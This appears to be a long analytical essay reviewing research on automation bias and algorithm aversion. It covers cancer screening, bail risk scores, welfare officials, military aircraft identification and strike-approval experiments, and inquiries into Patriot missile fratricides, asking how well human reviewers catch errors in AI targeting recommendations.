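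A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. A warning about a particular case can evidently help people who have already had general training. Such warnings depend on the other models not making the same mistake.

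Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors worked through similar cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so access to it closed about an eighth of the gap.

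A difference in the tasks may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the one in Pakistan. Goh's doctors had to write their own prompts, whereas the researchers wrote careful prompts for the model when it worked alone. Qazi's doctors could open a finished recommendation, which is closer to how targeting software puts a label or a ranked list on the screen. Training may also have mattered, and no trial has separated its effect from that of the task.

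### Screening software in daily use

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment can measure how people respond to a wrong suggestion, but they also decide how often one appears. If real screening software missed 10 per cent of cancers, and readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as in the NHS study, overall detection would fall by 3.2 points. Patients would still be better off if the software raised detection of the other cancers by more than 3.6 points.

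Results from clinics suggest that radiologists find more breast cancers when they use AI. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed more than 460,000 women in Germany's screening programme, where radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination. They found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests when they used AI. Because the radiologists chose when to use it, the two groups of examinations may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the trial found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and that AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

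Finding more cancers does not rule out omission errors, because readers could catch more of the cancers the software marks and still overlook ones it doesn't. Overlooked cancers often appear between screening rounds. In the MASAI trial, 1.55 cancers per thousand women appeared between rounds with AI and 1.76 without it (Gommers et al., 2026), so there was no sign that the software made readers miss more cancers overall.

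The order of work may explain part of the German result. One function of the software raised an alert only after the radiologist had judged an examination normal, and only if the software's own assessment differed strongly. The alert therefore could not anchor or replace the radiologist's first reading. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 3,959 alerts, so they were plainly not accepting whatever the software proposed. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another function labelled some examinations as normal in advance, which is closer to how a targeting folder works. Radiologists still sent some of these examinations for further review and found 20 cancers.

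Better results with software can hide a loss of skill in working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed. But if doctors did lose skill, comparing their aided and unaided work today would overstate the software's benefit, because their unaided work is worse than it was before the software was introduced.

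Deference in screening also long predates AI. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and the second can often see the first one's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the second reader agreed more often when the first was more experienced. The records showed no harm to patients, perhaps because following a better reader is often right. A commander who rarely disagrees with his best analyst may also be following better judgment, and if he agreed with software as often, that alone would not show that he defers to machines.

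### Judges who overrule the score

In much of the United States, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Kentucky made such a score mandatory in 2011 and told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond unless they gave a reason not to. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) calculated that 90 per cent of defendants would have been released immediately if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29 per cent were. Judges therefore rejected at least two thirds of the recommendations to release, and over time their decisions moved back towards their earlier practice.

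Whether this was algorithm aversion depends on whether the judges or the algorithm was right, which is hard to establish because no one can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by comparing judges who received similar cases but released different shares of them. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than it, apparently because they used relevant facts that the score left out and reacted less to a single striking detail in a file.

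The files of most of these judges would have shown plenty of disagreement with the software, but it protected nobody.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge an algorithm's score in some cases and withheld it in others. Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the score had little effect on the judge's decisions overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) used the same trial and found that seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve decisions on cash bail, and that following the algorithm alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's. These results concern one county and very few decision-makers, but they show why frequently overruling an algorithm cannot count as a fault until someone has compared the judge's decisions with the algorithm's recommendations.

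Judges may also have goals that the score does not measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where the risk score rated young offenders as higher risk because young people reoffend more. Judges partly offset this by sentencing young offenders more leniently. Likewise, an officer who rejects an accurate "fighter" label because the person is sixteen may disagree about what matters, and a measure of how accurately the officer predicts who is a fighter would miss that.

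### Welfare officials and selective trust

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong and nobody had told the workers, which created a nearly ideal test of whether they would follow bad advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

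Counsellors in Polish job centres, by contrast, rarely overrode their software. From 2014, it sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get, and a counsellor could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective could all have contributed. The rate alone does not show how many of the unchanged results were wrong. The Kentucky judges had the same formal power to reject a recommendation and used it at least a hundred times as often. Knowing that military officers have this power therefore gives very little indication of how they will use it.

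Trust can also depend on whom the advice is about. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of poor performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm had no more influence than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants also followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

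The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier result might also not apply to officials, or might have been due to chance. Direct evidence that officials trust advice selectively comes from Kentucky's courts. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges there overruled the presumption of release more often for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants.

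Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a person, so they could find no automation bias even if participants trusted both too much. Selective trust would be dangerous in targeting because an overall measure could miss it in a similar way. An analyst who already suspects men of a certain age or district would accept the label "fighter" for them and question it for others. Her overall approval rate might look acceptable even if most of the errors she let through fell on one group.

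### Pooled results

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review*, examined 74 studies. In the few that they could pool, people given wrong advice had a 26 per cent higher risk of a wrong decision than people without advice. An unaided error rate of 30 per cent would rise to about 38 per cent. This increase is far smaller than the fall from 80 to 20 per cent in the mammogram experiment, mainly because the review compared wrong advice with no advice rather than with correct advice.

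*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias even in people doing a single task, especially diagnosis. Psychologists had long thought it required competing tasks, as in a cockpit. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the bias depends on how much mental work it takes to verify the advice. Checking a diagnosis can mean repeating it from the beginning, whereas checking a gauge takes a glance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a later review of medical education, also reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to corroborate. It adds that explanations from the system do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

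*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision.

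Which party was better beforehand made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
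| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no good basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

This is a problem for targeting because armies find software most attractive for work that people do badly or slowly, such as searching millions of phone records for a pattern, and a human reviewer is least likely to improve on the software in that work. That alone does not justify removing the reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing people with and without software assistance is useful where law or ethics rules out full automation. A reviewer who rejects many valid targets but catches the few mistaken identifications might also be worth having, despite a low accuracy score.

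Results also varied greatly around the average, and most of the experiments took place outside real workplaces. Showing the AI's confidence, explaining its answers, or using experts instead of ordinary participants made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the work so that each party does what it does better, but only three of the experiments had tried this.

### How targeting differs

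A radiologist who misses a cancer may find out when the patient comes back with a lump. A judge's feedback is more one-sided, because he hears about people he released who committed crimes but never about people he detained who would have behaved well. An officer's feedback is probably skewed in the same direction, since a fighter he spared may turn up in the next attack, while the records may list a civilian he killed as a dead fighter. This should make him readier to accept recommendations to strike, much as Kentucky's judges were readier to reject recommendations to release. It is uncertain whether it also makes him trust the software more, because an officer who starts out sceptical never sees the software proved right. It is much safer to say that without feedback his trust will not match the system's real accuracy.

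Access to independent evidence is the difference that most clearly makes military analysts more likely to defer to the software. The Allegheny workers could compare the score with what a caller had told them, and a judge has the defendant in front of him. A targeting analyst may have only the phone records and drone footage that the software has already processed, and checking them properly could take hours. It is fairly safe to predict that she will let more wrong labels through than a call worker would, because the reviews on verification and the Allegheny records both support this. The difference largely disappears where she has a source of her own, such as an informant who knows the street.

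Lack of time probably has the same effect, though this is less certain. A quick decision is not necessarily a poor one. The median reading time in the NHS study was between 25 and 34 seconds, depending on the number of prompts, and the readers found most of the difficult cancers when they worked alone. But a mammogram examination is a small set of images of a kind that a specialist has seen thousands of times, while a folder can contain weeks of intelligence. More time does not guarantee scepticism, since Qazi's doctors had over 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice.

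People miss more targets as the targets become rarer, as Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He uses the example of ordinary screening, where about 0.4 per cent of women have cancer. The NHS test set could not reproduce this effect because two thirds of its cases were cancers. In the invented town, where 2 per cent of adults are fighters, rarity would lead an analyst to miss fighters. But if 95 per cent of the nominations that reach the commander are valid, civilians are the rare cases he has to notice, and the same tendency would make him approve too many nominations. The effect is well established in visual search, but nobody has shown that it is equally strong when people read folders.

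None of the studies above involved an opponent trying to fool the software. In war, fighters can swap phones, build decoys or copy the daily movements of civilians. Such deception makes the system less reliable, possibly within days and without any visible fault. Officers who trust it as much as before would then be relying on it too much, while those who expect deception might distrust it from the start. It is not known which reaction is more common, and the medical evidence does not help answer that question.

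Finally, a doctor's mistake harms a patient to whom he owes a duty of care and who can sue him. If an officer approves a mistaken strike, the dead are usually strangers on the other side of a war, and if he rejects a valid one, the people at risk may be his own troops. Those incentives alone would lead him to scrutinise a recommendation to strike less than a doctor scrutinises a recommendation to operate, and a recommendation to hold fire more. But omission bias and the possibility of a criminal investigation work against this, and the algorithm aversion reported in *Black Box Warfare* suggests that harm to strangers can still weigh heavily. The direction of the difference is therefore a guess, and it may vary between armies and over the course of a war.

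## Experiments on decisions to identify and strike targets

In several recent experiments, people decided in simulations whether an aircraft was hostile, whether to fire at a stranger, or whether to approve a strike. The results conflict. American students usually changed their decisions when a robot's advice contradicted them, although the advice was random. Labels on a screen had no detectable effect on Australian trainee officers, and Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from software than when it came from people.

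### Changing an answer about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some of the features were partly or wholly hidden.

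In most of these rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice (the switching rate). Right and wrong advice were equally common, so the advice should have contradicted about half of the first answers, whatever the participants' skill. If participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

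Horowitz and Kahn expected switching to rise and then fall with people's background in AI. They measured background by what people knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it or written programs. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

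The right-hand end of the curve is based on very few people. Three quarters of the roughly 9,000 participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Also, a lower switching rate is not necessarily better.

Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results is better evidence of judgment. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. People who guess and switch without regard to the quality of the advice would score about 50 per cent.

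Many participants could hardly do the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and the whole aircraft visible, participants were right 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Someone this unsure has a good reason to switch answers when told that an adviser has been extensively tested. People with better practice scores switched less often. Those who got all five practice answers right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

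Participants followed the human analyst more than the AI when the adviser was described as having completed its testing, but followed the AI more when the adviser was described as still in testing. The "extensive testing" description raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points for either adviser.

### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

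To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted switching to a wrong answer that the AI recommended as automation bias, and failing to follow its correct advice as algorithm aversion. The two table rows marked "about" are based on the assumption that half of the advice was wrong, as the design implies.

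| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of rounds with correct advice | about 90% | about 89% |

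After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public sample.

Their figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Each person completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice from the public (702 × 5 × 4/9) and 524 from the cadets. The reported totals are close to these numbers, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the participant's first answer. The count of "aversion" therefore appears to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

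The practice scores, 52 per cent correct for the public sample and 77 per cent for the cadets, give a rough idea of how much this matters. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, about 414 of the public's 718 cases and 199 of the cadets' 229 came from people who had already given the correct answer. The public would then have rejected correct advice in about four fifths of the rounds where they needed it, and the cadets in about half. The true figures could be quite different, because the rounds that counted had time limits and partly hidden features. But the nearly equal rates of 45 and 44 per cent do not show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion was more common than automation bias.

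Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. Their best evidence for good calibration is that cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the matched sample of the public hardly distinguished between them. Cadets treated human and AI advisers about the same.

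Other factors could explain the difference between the groups. Most cadets clearly understood the task, whereas the public sample was close to guessing even in the practice rounds. In the statistical model, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers from one American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets received course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of whether their answers were right.

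Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply is hard to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's curve, on which a modest change in AI background can alter how people respond to advice. However, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point analysis, so it is uncertain how far the curve applies there.

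The experiment could not detect omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Evidence that disappears and evidence that stays

People deferred to advice much more often when they could no longer check what they had seen. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 undergraduates act as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

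A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. It had told participants that it could process images but was fallible, and that the decision was theirs. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children, but never told them whether an answer was right.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and in 62 per cent their decision about the missile went against their original identification. They almost never changed an identification when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed.

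Participants were still somewhat selective about when they followed the robot. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, these figures imply that, when it did, they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. Participants who kept their answer had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who reversed. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

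Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust because the advice was worthless, but the participants did not know that. If a student is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, then whenever they disagree, the student should conclude that the robot has about a 61 per cent chance of being right. The best policy would then be to reverse every time. The mistake was to form a high opinion of the robot without any evidence of its accuracy. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent did reverse more often.

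A second experiment varied how human the robot looked and again found that participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with. The most humanlike robot had slightly more influence than the least humanlike one. The first experiment compared two versions of a robot, not a robot with a person, so participants may have reversed their decisions just as often on advice from any source.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no sign of such influence among 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each through the sight of a remotely controlled gun, and clicked a mouse to fire. Their orders were to protect colleagues and to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

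In one set of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software adds to video, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

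The experimenters had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led the trainees to ignore every label. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves to the output of an unfamiliar system. Unlike Holbrook's students, the trainees could look at the person throughout the clip.

The experiment does not support the concern that people defer to the labels, but with 81 participants it could have missed an effect large enough to matter. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that, for the sharper cabin clips, replacing a correct label with a wrong one could have cut correct decisions from 70 per cent to about 50 per cent without producing a clear result.

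Ignoring the labels may also have been a mistake. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their estimates imply that trainees watching the sharper cabin clips made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the person had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors if the trainees had paid attention to them.

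This could be action bias, but the trainees could equally have mistaken the camera for a weapon, which it can resemble when raised towards a colleague. For the sharper clips with a phone or a gun, the same kind of calculation gives over 90 per cent correct decisions for each object, so the trainees had no general habit of shooting whoever appeared.

### Whose recommendation is it?

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky's *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports the experiment that most resembles the approval of a planned strike. The researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system's interface. They aimed to compare decisions based on intelligence from AI with decisions based on intelligence from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

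Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers. Shereshevsky reports that the difference was especially clear when collateral damage was high and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

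This is a serious challenge to the assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. But approval rates cannot show how well people catch a system's mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 nominations are valid and 20 are not:

| Source of the nominations | Valid ones approved | Invalid ones approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% |
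| Software, with good review | 58 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 60% |
| Software, with bad review | 44 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 60% |

Reviewers approve fewer of the software's nominations in the last two rows. With good review, they stop 18 of the 20 mistakes, but with bad review they stop four and also reject 36 valid targets. An experimenter who knew only the approval rates would see the same scepticism towards the software in both rows and could not tell which reviewers were a useful safeguard.

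More detail removed the difference between the two sources, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that participants judged better. They may have examined the strikes more carefully, or become more willing to approve what the software proposed. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to include nominations known to be wrong and see whether the added detail leads participants to reject more of them.

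If the participants had good reason to consider intelligence from human analysts more reliable, they were right to approve more of it, and their preference was not algorithm aversion.

The effect may also be stronger at high collateral damage simply because a strike requires more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. For example, an officer might think that nominations from human analysts are right 90 per cent of the time and those from software 85 per cent. If a strike requires 75 per cent certainty, he approves both. If higher civilian harm raises the requirement to 88 per cent, he approves only the human analyst's nomination. His opinion of the software is the same in both cases, but the small difference in trust affects his decision only when the stakes are high.

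Approval also depends on how willing someone is to strike at all. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the experiments found higher approval among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. Random assignment would keep these traits from distorting the comparison between AI and human sources, but the overall approval rate is a poor measure of trust in either because it also reflects these traits. Another reader wondered whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching, since press reports from Gaza describe much quicker approvals.

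### What officers say they trust, and how advice changes moral choices

Surveys of trust provide indirect evidence. Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment on US military personnel. In this kind of experiment, people judge invented options whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the answers. One option might be a highly accurate but poorly supervised targeting aid, and another a less accurate aid under close human control.

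Such surveys suggest that American soldiers' trust in AI depends on the circumstances. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, an article on experimental evidence about US troops, concludes that their willingness to work with machines depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. According to Kahn and colleagues, Lushenko's work similarly shows that some military participants trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and supervise it.

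However, stated trust is a poor guide to how people handle a wrong recommendation. On the same questions, West Point cadets scored slightly higher for trust in AI than the matched public (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Trust also did not predict following wrong advice in the regression.

People may respond differently to an adviser they have worked with for a long time. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months on command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. Both assistants gathered intelligence and helped to validate targets. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. Their five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with six million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers,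 with four million.

After their first choice, the cadets received written advice from the assistant to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share who changed was 49 per cent with the robot assistant and 48 per cent with the human one. The cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more people died. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their first choice.

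The two advisers seem to have been about equally persuasive, but the human group had only 21 cadets, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It also had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answers because the exercise seemed to invite it, or because the advice reminded them of a consideration they had neglected.

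The experiment had no correct answer, so whether participants changed their minds does not show whether they were biased. It is relevant to targeting because proportionality also requires a person to weigh lives against other aims. An assistant that consistently emphasised one aim could influence that judgment without making a factual error, so a test of its accuracy would not detect the influence. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems present the competing values at the same time.

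### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as bias. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often participants switched their answers, *Black Box Warfare* compared approval rates for recommendations from different sources, and Dobos and colleagues tested whether labels changed the share of correct decisions. None of these experiments found that people deferred much more to AI than to human advice, but people can rely too much on both.

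The tasks also differed in ways that would be expected to change the results:

| Experiment | What participants could check | When the advice came | Result for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Aircraft partly or wholly hidden features | After a first answer | 16 to 25% switched, depending on AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | Aircraft visible enough to check | After a first answer | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice |
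| Holbrook and colleagues | Only a memory of brief images | After a first answer | 58% reversed when the robot disagreed |
| Dobos and colleagues | Live view of the person | During the decision | No detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence with more or less detail | Before the decision | Less willing to approve than with human intelligence |

Holbrook's students and the Australian trainees differed most because the trainees could see more for themselves. The students had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against, while the trainees had the person in front of them. This fits the finding from medicine that people defer more when advice is hard to verify. People's confidence in what they see seems to matter as well as the quality of the evidence, since the trainees apparently ignored the labels even in clips where what they saw was misleading.

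An analyst could have clear footage of one target and only a score based on phone records for another on the same day, so it makes little sense to ask whether officers in general trust AI too much.

Warnings explain less than Dobos and colleagues suggest. Holbrook's robot also presented itself as fallible, and the students still gave way most of the time. People who are told only that a system can make mistakes do not learn when to disregard it. The warning may prompt them to check the system's advice if they can, but otherwise they have no obvious way to use it. The cadets did respond to a description of how much testing an adviser had undergone, which is more specific than a general warning.

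Participants in the aircraft experiments and in Holbrook's may have deferred less because they committed to an answer before they heard the recommendation. The aircraft experiments also reminded participants of their first answer when they made their final choice. An analyst who finds the label already in the target folder has no first answer to defend. If she agrees with the label, her agreement would not be recorded as a change of answer, though the software might have caused it.

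The answer-first design is still useful because it shows what the person would have decided without help. To measure the effect of order, researchers could give the same nominations to two groups of officers, with one group recording a judgment before seeing the label and the other seeing the label from the start. If the group that saw the label from the start accepted more false labels but no more correct ones, seeing the label early would have made its review worse.

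The stakes were imaginary, as in the cockpit simulations, but the Israeli participants were more hesitant about software when more civilians were at risk. Danger to one's own side may also make people reject machines. Schneider and Macdonald, cited by Brookings, found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire, though others, especially drone operators, contested this. But fear for those troops could also lead an officer to approve a recommendation he distrusts.

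Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures, which these experiments did not include, could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Even officers as well calibrated as the West Point cadets would then follow bad advice because of the rules. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

The experiments on identifying targets differ most from a busy targeting cell in the number of decisions people make. Participants made ten or twelve decisions each, and the advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiments. People have no chance to become complacent in ten rounds with unreliable advice, so the low rate among the cadets may not last through a month of mostly correct recommendations.

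A realistic test would take a long time. If 5 per cent of target nominations were wrong, an officer would have to review 400 of them to encounter 20 errors. At five minutes each, the reviews would take each participant more than 33 hours.

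## Accident and strike inquiries

Official inquiries, unlike experiments, examine decisions that killed people, and some trace those decisions second by second. The best-documented cases include an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

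On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptor missiles to them. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry reconstructed the event from the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

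The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

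The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying the aircraft as a missile, so the query was not an independent check on the symbol, although it may have looked like one. The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land.

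Invented figures show how misleading such a symbol can be. Suppose 2,000 friendly flights descend near a battery during a war, and one in 200 has an IFF that isn't working and a flight path that meets the criteria. The crew will see ten false symbols. If the enemy fires one real anti-radiation missile, the symbol is right one time in 11. A crew who expect to die if the symbol is right might still reasonably fire at those odds, but they would need to know the odds to decide. This crew had been trained on generic threats, but not on threats specific to Iraq or on how to recognise a false alarm.

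The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the crew as fully trained and FlightGlobal described them as newly trained, which may both be correct.

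Kahn and colleagues, in their CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the Patriot shootings as a case of automation bias. But Jovchevski and colleagues' definition requires accessible evidence against the machine's output, and the crew had hardly any. The criticism fits the Army better, because it chose to train crews to trust a classification more than it deserved, and the crew followed that training.

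### The F/A-18 and Hawley's analysis

The Register (2004) reported that in early April another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The system had again misclassified a friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot bombed the radar.

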